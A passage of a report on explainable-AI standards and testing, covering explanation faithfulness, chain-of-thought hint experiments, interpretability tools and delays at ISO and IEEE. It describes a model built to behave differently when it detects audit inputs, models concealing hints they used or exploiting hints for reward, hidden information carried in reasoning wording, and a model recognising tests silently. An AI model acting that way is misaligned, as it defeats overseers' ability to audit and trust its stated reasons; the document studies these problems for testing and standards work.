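An explanation can also match a model's outputs without giving the model's real reasons. The rule about debts matched the postcode network in 92% of cases, even though it gave the wrong reason. Phillips and colleagues describe how someone could deceive an auditor deliberately. LIME and similar tools query a model with slightly altered inputs, which often look unlike real ones. A dishonest bank could build a model that uses postcodes for real applications but switches to a harmless rule whenever an input looks artificial, so the tool would report the harmless rule.

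In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter surrogate, which must match the model on every recorded observation. Whenever a new case contradicts the surrogate, its maintainers must revise it and document the changes. This would remove the 60 errors and give auditors a record to inspect. Müller and colleagues do not claim that such a surrogate reveals the model's true reasoning, and it is not guaranteed to match the model on unrecorded cases.

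### Asking people

Some testers measure whether people can use an explanation. In forward simulation, participants see an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and its output, and predict what would happen if the input changed. Other testers measure whether an explanation helps people make better decisions, or ask people how satisfied they are with it.

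These versions can give very different results. People taught the bank's 40% debt rule could predict 92% of the postcode network's decisions, so they would do well at forward simulation. Counterfactual simulation would reveal the error as soon as they were asked what the network would decide if an applicant from the district paid off her debts.

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) identified 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 128, or 0.7%, reported a human study. Many of the others may not have needed one, such as papers on faster computation, but standards committees still have little evidence to work with.

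*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports discouraging results from one of the larger recent experiments. The experiment compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they treat missing features. The 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, some without an explanation. The screen layout stayed the same, so only the content of the explanations varied.

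No version reliably improved the accuracy of participants' decisions. Several made people more confident, and the conditional version, which can give credit to features the model doesn't use, raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%. The technical measures were poor predictors of what people found helpful. The version with a baseline of zero had the best deletion score of all eight, yet participants were significantly more likely than average to call it confusing.

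The experiment used tables of data and short sessions, and people might learn to use the explanations better over months. Its results are still a good reason not to substitute a deletion score for a test with people.

Tests on people are not a safe substitute for tests of accuracy either. People can find a false explanation clear, and they can reject a true one because it looks wrong. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* cites a chest X-ray benchmark on which all seven saliency methods did significantly worse than radiologists. Comparing saliency maps with doctors' markings shows whether the maps point to the disease. If a network relied on a hospital's watermark in the corner, an accurate map would highlight the watermark and score poorly. In NIST's terms, tests on people mostly measure whether an explanation is meaningful, so a standard would need a separate test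 for explanation accuracy.

### Building in the right answer

Sarpong and Commey describe a way to test explanation methods against a known answer. Researchers insert giveaway words into text data, train a model, and verify that the model uses them. They then check whether an explanation method ranks those words near the top.

A lending version of the test might start with invented applications in which only the postcode decides the outcome. The laboratory would train a network on them and change postcodes one at a time to confirm that the network had learned the pattern. It would then run each explanation tool on 1,000 refusals and count how often the tool ranked the postcode first. Unlike most of the tests above, this one could have a simple pass mark, such as 950 out of 1,000.

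*AllotNet* (2026) shows how to make this kind of test harder to game. AllotNet is an interpretable model of how people would allocate humanitarian aid, and its developers tested it on an artificial population with planted preferences. They fixed the pass marks before training and withheld those that would have revealed the size of a planted effect. In one published check, the model's ranking of seven criteria had to correlate at 0.85 or higher with the planted ranking and have the same top three. The developers warned that a result of "8/8" covered only the eight coded checks and did not confirm every conclusion in their specification.

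The main objection is that planted models may be easier to explain than real ones. A tool that finds one decisive postcode could miss a combination of twelve features in a bank's actual network. A laboratory can check a scale with known weights because it can assume that the scale will treat unknown weights the same way, but that assumption isn't safe for neural networks. Planted tests are therefore more useful for identifying bad tools than for certifying good ones, though they would still be considerably better than no test.

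### Simpler models and narrower standards

A bank can avoid much of the problem by using an inherently interpretable model, such as a short list of rules that an auditor can read and check. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues for extending this approach to far larger systems. According to the paper, post hoc methods can succeed but cannot guarantee faithful results, because ordinary training rewards good predictions without tying them to variables a person can inspect.

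The theory partly supports this position. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for every case only if it is already simple. If so, post hoc explanations are most dependable for simple models, which need them least. The usual reply is that complex models often predict better, and a bank that misjudges more applicants also harms people. How much accuracy a simple model would lose varies from one dataset to another, so a standard could allow networks but require the bank to measure this loss before choosing one.

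The other option is to stop looking for a general measure. Bilodeau and colleagues stress that the impossibility results are much less limiting once the user states a specific question, because a tester can then ignore the attribution scores and query the model directly. In their example of a model with ten features, whose output cannot change faster than its inputs, a tester wants to know whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%. Catching at least 90% of the sensitive models, with no false alarms, takes about 20,000 evaluations. For a single feature, their formula gives only five. The number of evaluations rises exponentially with the number of features, so a narrow question needs far fewer.

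A standard for lending could use this approach to test whether a model relies on postcodes. The tester would take 1,000 refused applications, rerun each with 20 other postcodes and nothing else changed, and report how many refusals became approvals. Two laboratories using the same model, applications and postcodes would get the same number. If an applicant's refusal depended on her postcode, a letter from the bank giving her debts as the reason would contradict the bank's own test results.

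This test would miss a model that identified the district from the branch address, unless the standard required the tester to change the address as well. It would also be no use to a hospital. Experts in each field, such as lending or radiology, would have to write their own test, which would require more committees and documents than one general standard on explainability.

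## Do the standards fit large language models?

A postcode test suits a model with a fixed list of inputs. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, accepts almost any text and writes text in reply. If a bank used one to assess loans, a refused applicant could ask it for a reason and get a fluent answer in seconds. IEEE 7001 and ISO/IEC TS 6254 are both worded broadly enough to cover such a system, but it is hard to check whether the answer is true, and researchers have not agreed on a test.

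### Old definitions and new models

IEEE finished the text of IEEE 7001 almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A chatbot can answer "why did you just do that?" on the day it launches, but the answer meets the standard only if it is also honest.

Suppose the bank gives the model a woman's application together with a loan officer's note, "I would turn this one down." The model refuses her and explains the decision in two careful paragraphs about her debts, without mentioning the note. When the bank deletes only the note, the model approves her, which shows that the note caused the refusal.

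ISO/IEC TS 6254 applies to chatbots through its definition of a decision. The March 2025 draft defines a decision as content that a system produces to fulfil its task, and gives a sentence and an image as examples. This definition works better for a loan refusal than for a 500-word letter, because someone could ask about the refusal in the letter, its tone or a single sentence, and each might have a different cause. The published specification's contents list has no heading on generative models. The draft's abbreviations include convolutional neural networks, an older design used mainly for images, but not large language models.

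Many current models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. In TS 6254's terms, this falls somewhere between rationale-based processing and a rationale generated as an auxiliary output. The model uses its written reasoning when it produces the answer, but it can also use the officer's note directly, so the note can affect the decision without appearing in the written steps.

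AI agents, which carry out tasks by running programs and sending messages, fit IEEE 7001 better in one respect. Their actions pass through ordinary software that can record them, so a developer could fairly easily produce a time-stamped log for investigators. But the reasons in the log would be as hard to check as a chatbot's.

Both bodies have started work on generative AI. SC 42 is working on an amendment to its vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, and on the Singapore-led testing project. IEEE has opened P3419, on evaluating large language models, and P7018, on the security and trustworthiness of generative pretrained models. A working group could add a test of explanations to such a project, but it would first need a method that two laboratories could repeat.

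### Experiments with planted hints

The most common experiment works much like the officer's note. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. The six types of hint included a remark that a professor favoured option C and an answer in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint.

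*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes a study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint also tended to be longer, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more truthful. Chen and colleagues then trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a high score. The models exploited hints more often but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

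Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, including some released in early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of the six types of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. The share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged hints least often when the hints appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%). A model's family and training predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

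These results depend heavily on which classifier scores the answers. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion paper, applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 influenced answers. A search for set phrases counted 74.4% as faithful, and adding a panel of language models as judges raised this to 82.6%. A separate judge, which required the hint to play a real part in the reasoning, counted 69.7%. If a standard set a pass mark of 80% without naming the classifier, the same transcripts could pass or fail depending on which one a laboratory used.

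Customers often see only the final answer, which may reveal less than the reasoning does. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for hint-related keywords in each part separately:

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of 10,506 influenced cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

One model, GPT-OSS-120B, did not mention the hint in any of its 819 influenced answers. The gap between the reasoning and the answers may be partly an artefact, because the reasoning is usually much longer and the keywords include ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern". Even so, an assessor who read only the answers would probably miss many cases in which a hint had influenced the model.

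The problem also occurs without planted hints, which are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in ordinary use, such as a model arguing for "yes" both when asked whether X is bigger than Y and when asked whether Y is bigger than X. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes failures that involve no false statement, in which the reasoning left out important parts of the decision, so nobody could have predicted the model's action from it.

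*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports evidence in favour of models' explanations. Other models tried to predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, so predictors that got 70 cases out of 100 right on their own would get about 80 right with the explanations. However, an explanation can predict most decisions and still name the wrong cause, as the rule about debts did for the postcode network.

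Language models also give different answers from run to run, which is one reason *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers existing faithfulness tests unsuitable for their explanations. Suppose the bank's model refuses the woman in seven runs out of ten with the officer's note and in four out of ten without it. The note clearly affects the model's decisions, but these figures don't show whether it caused the particular refusal she received. A standard would have to specify the number of runs and require testers to judge the explanations against the change in the refusal rate.

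### Different failures need different tests

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) says that written reasoning can be unfaithful in at least three ways and that no single test detects them all. The table applies the paper's categories to the loan.

| Failure | In the loan example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then makes up reasons | The note leads to the refusal, and the model writes about debts | Plant a cue and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
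| The model needs the extra text to work out the answer, but the words do not describe the working | The paragraphs on debts give it room for some other calculation | Cut or alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | "However" instead of "but" stands for a bad postcode | Reword the reasoning and see whether performance drops |

Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. None of the companies had reported a full set of such tests, and those that published results measured faithfulness differently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that training a model to do better on one test may not improve its results on other measures.

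The newest models make written reasoning a weaker basis for a standard. In September 2026 OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, which means that reading its reasoning reveals less about its behaviour. It can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. A test that relies on written reasoning and worked well on the models of 2025 could therefore miss more of what happens in the newer models.

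*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) recommends that developers keep using written reasoning for communication and monitoring. Anyone who cited it as evidence of interpretability would also have to report how they had tested its faithfulness.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also look for the officer's note in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. These are hard to read because a single unit often responds to unrelated things. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a well-known unit in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than units stores several unrelated concepts in the same units.

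A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to unpack them. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer, perhaps 4,000 numbers for each word.
2. They train the autoencoder to turn each list into a much longer one, perhaps 100,000 "features", and then to rebuild the original list from it. Nearly all the features must be zero for any given word.
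3. They collect the passages that activate each feature most strongly, and a person or another language model writes a label for it.
4. They turn a feature up or down in the original model and watch how the output changes.

In a common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, where x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here x is the original list of activations, x̂ is the rebuilt one and b is a constant. The strength of feature i is fᵢ, which cannot be negative, and dᵢ is the pattern of activations that the feature adds. The number λ sets the penalty for using many features, so raising it makes the result easier to read but less accurate.

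In the loan example, researchers might find a feature that they label "a colleague disapproves". If switching the feature off turned the refusal into an approval, that would be good evidence that the note influenced the model, regardless of the model's written reasons.

Under a standard, two laboratories would have to find the same feature, but they might find different ones. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting numbers. Only about 30% of the features in one large autoencoder also appeared in another run.

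Reconstruction was also poor in earlier work. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model typically made it predict text only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. An explanation based on such an autoencoder could easily omit whatever determined the loan decision.

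Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, yet automated scoring rated their features about as interpretable as those of trained models. The features may reflect patterns in the text, which survive in an untrained network. Some saliency maps likewise barely changed when researchers randomised a network. A high score for readable labels would not show that the features explain what the model learned, though a laboratory could include a random model as a control.

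Researchers now also disagree about whether they need this unpacking. An essay by Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, offers the working hypothesis that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and can understand most units directly. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that individual units in language models are predictable and can be described concisely. If the hypothesis is right, a standard that required sparse autoencoders would measure the wrong thing.

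### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025, tries to explain how features combine to produce an answer, which a list of features does not show. It works on one prompt at a time. Researchers replace part of the network with a more readable substitute built from sparse features. They calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output, and draw the results as a graph. After removing weak links and grouping similar features, they test the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model.

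In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which strongly suggests that it had used the state as an intermediate step.

In another example, the model correctly added 36 and 59, using one path to estimate the total and another to work out the last digit. When asked how it did this, it described the school method of carrying the one. That method does give 95, so the reply could arguably count as a justification under TS 6254, but it was not a rationale, because the model had not used that method.

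Anthropic's researchers got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a short prompt could take a person hours to analyse, and the method did not explain what determined which earlier words the model attended to. Two assessors could also remove different links or group the features differently. A standard could fix some of these choices, but it would still need a rule for the prompts on which the method fails.

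### A benchmark for interpretability methods

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, offers a common way to compare such methods across four tasks and five models. One of its two tracks tests how well methods find the connections that matter for a task, and the other tests whether they can find where a model stores a particular intermediate result.

Arithmetic illustrates the second track. The model has to carry a one in 27 + 15 but not in 22 + 15. If a method has found where the model stores the carry, copying that part of the activations from the first sum into the second should change the second answer from 37 to 47. Because researchers know in advance what should happen, they can score the method without judging whether its explanation sounds sensible.

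Attribution methods, which estimate how much each component contributes to the output, were among the best at finding important connections. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the network's ordinary units at locating known intermediate results. A method that uses examples with the right answers did best, but researchers must know what they are looking for. An assessor could use it to search the loan model for the officer's opinion, but might never think to search for a cause nobody suspected.

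The benchmark is probably the closest thing to a standard test in this field, but its tasks are far simpler than assessing a loan, and its developers intend to keep changing it as methods improve. A standards body would have to cite a dated version and update the reference often.

### Turning activations into text

Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain fully how a network works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described this change at Google DeepMind. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that Anthropic's team was also prioritizing safety work that could pay off within 6 to 18 months. Full explanations had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was proving tractable.

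One tool for doing this is the natural language autoencoder, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). It starts as two copies of the language model being studied. One learns to describe a list of activations in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. In the loan example, the description "a colleague wants a refusal" would help the second copy if the activations contained that information.

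The researchers used the tool when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found signs, supported by independent methods, that the model had sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand, so the two copies could, in principle, converge on wording that helps with reconstruction but misleads a human reader. An accurate description might also include information that the model held but did not use, so an assessor would still have to change the activations and see whether the decision changes.

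Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring systems, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A certifier would have even less reason to rely on one alone, because it would be using one language model's account to check another's.

### What an assessor can see

Many of these tests require access that outsiders do not have. A bank that rents a language model usually sends it text and receives text back, which makes the model a closed box in the terms of TS 6254. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI's reasoning models give users summaries of their reasoning and withhold the original. The level of access determines what an assessor can test:

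| Access | What the assessor can do |
|---|---|
| Final answers | Remove the officer's note and see whether the decision changes |
| Summaries of reasoning | Look for a mention of the note, without knowing whether the model or the summary left it out |
| Original reasoning | Check directly whether it mentions the note |
| Original reasoning, with permission to edit it | Cut or reword the reasoning and see whether the answer changes |
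| Weights and activations | Use sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing or natural language autoencoders |

Developers have reasons to restrict access. Rivals could train their own models on the original reasoning, which may also contain dangerous information that the final answer omits. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving the reasoning and relevant details of the model's design only to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the company. There is some precedent for this, since several developers shared original reasoning with METR, a non-profit evaluator, for a risk assessment in early 2026. Anthropic has said it would generally try to share design details that are highly relevant to such an assessment, but it also warned about leaks.

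These arrangements are voluntary, and access to a model's reasoning does not include access to its weights. The higher levels in the draft of IEEE 7001 give safety certifiers the source code, but this would help them much less with a language model than with a conventional program, because the code specifies how the network runs while the weights contain what it has learned. A version of the standard for language models would need to give certifiers the weights or let them run their tests on the developer's computers.

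## Why does it take so long to agree a standard?

Rewriting IEEE 7001 or TS 6254 for language models would mean starting a new project, and neither IEEE nor ISO works quickly. ISO says that a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. TS 6254 took just over four and a half years, and IEEE's P2976 is still unfinished after more than five. Much of the delay has little to do with explainability, since other AI projects were slow too. But explainability did add to it, mainly while experts were drafting a first text for national bodies to consider.

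### The route through ISO and IEC

A proposal for a new standard often comes from a national body. If SC 42 accepts it, the text goes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Vote and normal time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members decide whether to start | 12 weeks; two thirds of those voting must agree, and at least five must commit to the work |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group write the text | No national vote |
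| Committee draft | National bodies comment and the experts respond | 8 to 16 weeks a round, until there is consensus |
| Draft International Standard | National bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks; two thirds of participating members voting must approve, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be negative |
| Final draft | National bodies vote yes or no | 8 weeks; the same thresholds |
| Publication | ISO and IEC release the text | No vote |

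Each of the last two votes on an ISO standard needs approval from 75% of the bodies voting, according to ISO's *International Standards in process* (2023). If 60 countries voted, 16 objections would stop a text. A committee can repeat the draft International Standard stage if the text isn't ready, and can skip the final vote if it makes no technical changes, according to *Proposed ISO Standard on Risk Management of AI*, a guide to the process by the law firm CMS.

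A technical specification such as TS 6254 has a shorter approval process. After the committee draft, it needs only one more vote, in which two thirds of the participating members who vote must approve it.

Ballots account for little of the total time. An accepted project for an International Standard spends 28 weeks in ballots, or about six and a half months, if it has one eight-week round of committee comments. Most of the remaining time goes on writing the standard and answering comments. If 20 national bodies each send 30 comments on a draft, and the experts spend five minutes on each comment, they need 50 hours, which is almost six months of weekly two-hour calls.

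ISO also assigns each project a time track. ANSI's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2025) lists 36 months for a new project on bamboo veneer and 18 for one on the Earth's standard atmosphere. ISO/IEC registered TS 6254 on 11 February 2021, and it was due 45 months later, on 11 November 2024. That would fit a 36-month track plus the nine-month extension ISO allows, so the committee had probably already used its extension when it missed the due date by another ten months.

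### The route through IEEE

At IEEE, a group first submits a project authorisation request (PAR), which sets the title, scope and expiry date. The New Standards Committee reviews the request and the IEEE SA Standards Board approves it. The new PARs that IEEE considered in October 2025 run until December 2029, so each group has about four years.

Once the working group has finished a draft, the balloting group votes on it. Its members must be balanced between interests such as producers and users. At least 75% of them must return a ballot, and at least 75% of the yes and no votes must be in favour. The working group answers the comments and sends any changes back to the voters. A review committee, RevCom, then checks that everyone followed the procedure, and the Standards Board gives final approval.

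Anyone with relevant expertise can help write a draft, but IEEE's project listing *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* notes that experts must buy an annual membership or pay a fee for each ballot to vote.

IEEE also expected the writing to take much longer than the voting. *P2976* (2021), the original authorisation for its explainability project, allowed 35 months for drafting, until January 2024, and six more for the ballot, comments and submission to RevCom.

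### How long the projects took

The table counts from registration at ISO and IEC, or from the first PAR at IEEE, to publication.

| Document | Start | Planned finish | Published | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 6254, explainability | 11 February 2021 | November 2024 | 5 September 2025 | 55 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, management systems | 26 August 2020 | | 18 December 2023 | 40 |
| ISO/IEC 22989, vocabulary | About April 2018 | March 2022 | 19 July 2022 | About 51 |
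| ISO/IEC TS 8200, controllability | Between November 2020 and September 2021 | | April 2024 | 30 to 42 |
| IEEE 7001, transparency | 7 December 2016 | | 4 March 2022 | 63 |
| IEEE 2894, guide to explainable AI | 3 June 2020 | | 30 August 2024 | 51 |
| IEEE P2976, explainability requirements | 10 February 2021 | July 2024 | Not approved by 17 September 2026 | 67 so far |

IEEE SA (2020) authorised a project with the same number and title as IEEE 2894 under its committee for learning technology. The guide's web page gives a later date, 29 June 2023, for a PAR under the AI Standards Committee. That is less than eight months before the board approved the guide, so counting from 2023 makes the process look much faster and leaves out most of the work.

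ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2021* (2021) lists three new projects on trustworthiness from the previous year, covering explainability, controllability and the evaluation of quality. All three became technical specifications. The one on quality came out in January 2024 as TS 25058, and the one on controllability followed that April. TS 6254, on explainability, took another 17 months, although all three had the same parent committee, were the same type of document and were affected by the pandemic.

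ISO/IEC 42001 took 15 months less than TS 6254, even though it is a full International Standard and so faced a longer series of votes. It had reached the committee draft stage by September 2021, at most 13 months after ISO/IEC registered it. TS 6254 did not reach the draft stage until June 2023, after 28 months. The whole 15-month gap therefore arose while experts were still working on the text among themselves. Some of it was not the fault of TS 6254's drafters, who had no template, whereas the drafters of 42001 could follow ISO's other management system standards.

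ISO/IEC 22989 took about 51 months, even though it didn't require solving any problem in explainability. (The start date is approximate, based on the Japanese Standards Association's (2019) record that SC 42 set up the responsible working group in April 2018.) The standard is a vocabulary, so the working group had to agree on what the basic terms of AI mean. The two slowest ISO/IEC projects in the table are the ones in which definitions mattered most.

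If 40 months is normal for SC 42, about a quarter of the time that TS 6254 took was extra. This is a rough estimate from a handful of projects, and losing one good editor could cause a delay that long.

IEEE projects often run late, even when the science is old. In October 2025, IEEE's New Standards Committee recommended extensions for 29 projects. These included P2976, but also a test procedure for single-phase induction motors, which engineers have been building since the nineteenth century. Another was P2863, on how organisations should govern AI, whose approved draft went on sale only in September 2026 (IEEE, 2026). The recommendations cover only projects that asked for more time, so they don't show what share of IEEE's work runs late.

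The two IEEE projects on explainable AI make a more informative comparison. The guide, IEEE 2894, was approved 44 months after its first PAR. P2976 was not among the new standards that IEEE SA (2026) approved between June and September 2026. The guide can describe ten methods without ruling on any of them, whereas P2976 has to define mandatory requirements for which systems may be called explainable. That difference probably affected their progress, though the two groups also had different resources.

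### Too few people for too many projects

Workload is the best-documented cause of delay. The experts who write ISO and IEEE standards get no pay from either body for the work, so they have to fit it around their jobs. IEEE expected about 20 people to be active on P2976. If each gave two hours a week, the group would supply 40 hours a week, as much as one full-time employee.

SC 42's programme has also grown faster than its membership. It had 24 active projects and 33 participating members in 2021. By September 2025 it had 61 projects and 49 participating members, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). In the year before that report, the committee published 8 documents and added 17 projects. At 8 documents a year, it would need more than seven years to finish all 61 projects, though many of those were new and the pace may rise.

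The committee has more than 800 experts, or about 13 per project, but experts can sit on several projects and many attend few meetings. The 2021 plan listed training new editors as a challenge and "call fatigue" as an effect of the pandemic. Before the pandemic, subgroups met face to face only during the weeks of the two annual plenary meetings, so a dispute that experts could not settle on a call might wait months to be discussed in person.

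All this applies to every SC 42 project. It helps explain why 42001 took 40 months, but not why TS 6254 needed 15 more.

### Consensus and disputed terms

Consensus slows the work because a majority cannot simply outvote a substantial objection. ISO/IEC JTC 1 reported that SC 42 set up an ad hoc group on comment resolution and decided at its Berlin meeting in April 2023 to carry out the group's recommendations. The need for such a group suggests that the committee had found comments difficult to resolve.

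The need for agreement affected SC 42 from the beginning. JTC 1 resolved to create it in 2017, but final approval came only in May 2018, after members passed a resolution adding societal concerns to its programme. The disagreement delayed approval by months at most, and resolving it settled who would deal with ethics, a question that could have caused much longer arguments later.

Disputed terms better explain the extra time on TS 6254. At the January 2023 workshop, almost two years after registration, participants were still debating what explainability meant and whether to include the word "faithful" in the definitions. The title also changed, from "explainability" in the draft to "explainability and interpretability" in the published version.

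ISO/IEC admit in the introduction that the field suffers from "a certain terminological inconsistency", and they dealt with it by using explainability as an umbrella term. That was a sensible way to finish, but it left the main disagreement unresolved, because the bank's letter about debts can still arguably count as an explanation.

A dispute like this is partly scientific, because researchers have no agreed test of faithfulness that a committee could cite when writing "faithful" into a definition. A national body can therefore reasonably object that nobody could check compliance, and the easiest way to meet the objection is to delete the word.

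### Companies and countries

Companies have reasons to influence these documents. A supplier whose product gives Shapley scores would like them to count as an explanation, while a supplier of simple rule-based models would prefer a stricter definition. According to the authorisation for P2976, developers are constrained by their products, their customers and "conflicting interests".

The clearest example of corporate involvement, however, is IEEE 2894, a finished project led by the Chinese digital bank WeBank. Cheng (2020), in *Project to set standard on Explainable AI approved*, reported that 21 institutions and companies joined the first meeting, including Tencent, Huawei and the retailer JD. The group elected a WeBank scientist, Fan Lixin, as chair and a data officer from China Asset Management as vice-chair. A bank that wants a document can give its staff time to write it, which may be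 why the guide overtook P2976. But a group with so many members from one country's technology and finance companies may overlook the needs of people refused loans in other countries.

None of this shows that a company deliberately held up TS 6254 or P2976. Evidence of that would have to come from ballot comments and minutes, which committees mostly do not publish.

The evidence that national rivalry has caused delays is weaker still. Governments care who leads AI standards, as China's announcement of 78 of them suggests, and the voting rules let a group of countries block a standard. If all 49 participating members voted on a technical specification, 17 could stop it. SC 42's business plans do not list rivalry as a challenge, although members are unlikely to complain about each other in a document that they all receive. Rivalry may even speed up some work, because a country that wants credit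 for a standard has a reason to supply editors and host meetings. It is a plausible cause of future delays, but it doesn't explain why controllability, which is at least as political a subject, went through faster than explainability.

### Research that moves during drafting

When ISO and IEC registered TS 6254, most work on explainability concerned models that classify images or score applications. ChatGPT came out 21 months later. By the time the final draft circulated in March 2025, researchers had published impossibility theorems for feature attribution and shown that popular methods give conflicting explanations. Anthropic released its circuit tracing work that month.

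SC 42 acknowledges in both its 2021 and 2025 plans that people now work out the uses of a technology, test the business case and write the standards at the same time. In older industries, engineers usually had years of experience with a product before a committee wrote down the common practice.

A changing field could delay a standard by forcing its drafters to keep rewriting it. With TS 6254, the more visible effect is that the text was already dated when it came out. The final draft's list of abbreviations had no entry for large language models, so the drafters do not seem to have spent their extra months reorganising the document around them. Six months after publication, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026), a paper by nearly 50 researchers, called for an "overdue paradigm shift" away from the existing approaches.

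### The case for waiting

Some delay may be useful, because a standard that requires a weak method can spread it to thousands of products and make it expensive to remove.

IEEE's first Wi-Fi standard, 802.11 (1997), included an encryption method called WEP. Cryptographers published a practical way to break it in 2001, and IEEE approved a proper replacement in 2004. By then shops, offices and homes were full of equipment that used WEP. In 2005 thieves got into the network of the American retailer TJX through a shop's poorly protected Wi-Fi and eventually stole data on at least 45 million payment cards.

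Something similar could have happened with explanations. If a 2017 standard had required medical imaging software to show a saliency map, many suppliers might have chosen Guided Backpropagation. The method failed the randomisation tests a year later, so hospitals would have owned certified software whose explanations gave little information about the model, and the suppliers would have had a good commercial reason to defend their certificates.

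Using this as an argument for general delay has two problems. First, weak methods also spread without standards. SHAP, for example, became popular even though neither ISO nor IEEE required it. During a delay, people choose methods based on habit and marketing. Second, users would have lost the large benefits that Wi-Fi brought from 1997 onwards if IEEE had waited for perfect encryption.

The case for waiting also depends on what a document requires. Requiring a particular method is risky, but requiring a supplier to name its method, state its baseline and keep a log is much safer, because those duties would still make sense if a better method appeared. The case for waiting is therefore strong for the part of P2976 that would label systems "fully explainable". It hardly applies to TS 6254, which requires no method and could have been published in 2023 with little risk of locking anyone into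 one.

### Attempts to speed things up

NIST is trying to shorten the stage at which TS 6254 fell behind. In a pilot it announced in March 2025, NIST collects suggestions from anyone interested, writes a preliminary text called a "zero draft", and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. That summer it published outlines for two zero drafts, one on documenting datasets and models and the other on testing and evaluating AI.

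If a ready-made text had brought TS 6254 to committee draft as quickly as 42001, and everything afterwards had taken the same time, publication would have come around June 2024. This is optimistic because the experts would still have had to agree on what explainability means. A zero draft also has to pass every normal ballot, and other countries may treat a text from an American agency as an American position. The scheme is too new to have a record of finished international standards, and neither of the first two outlines is mainly about explanation methods.

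Attempts to shorten the process have had mixed results. ISO and IEC chose to publish a technical specification for explainability, which removed one round of national voting, but the project still took longer than a full International Standard on management systems. Fast-track adoption worked better for IEEE 7000, which ISO and IEC published about six months after opening the ballot. This saved them from repeating the work, but it did not shorten the years IEEE volunteers had already spent writing the standard.

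IEEE could also issue P2976 for trial use, but the project's original authorisation specifies full use. A trial version could set provisional tests for "partially explainable" systems and let laboratories report where those tests failed. IEEE could then revise the standard or let it expire. This would suit explainable AI because nobody yet knows which tests will work.

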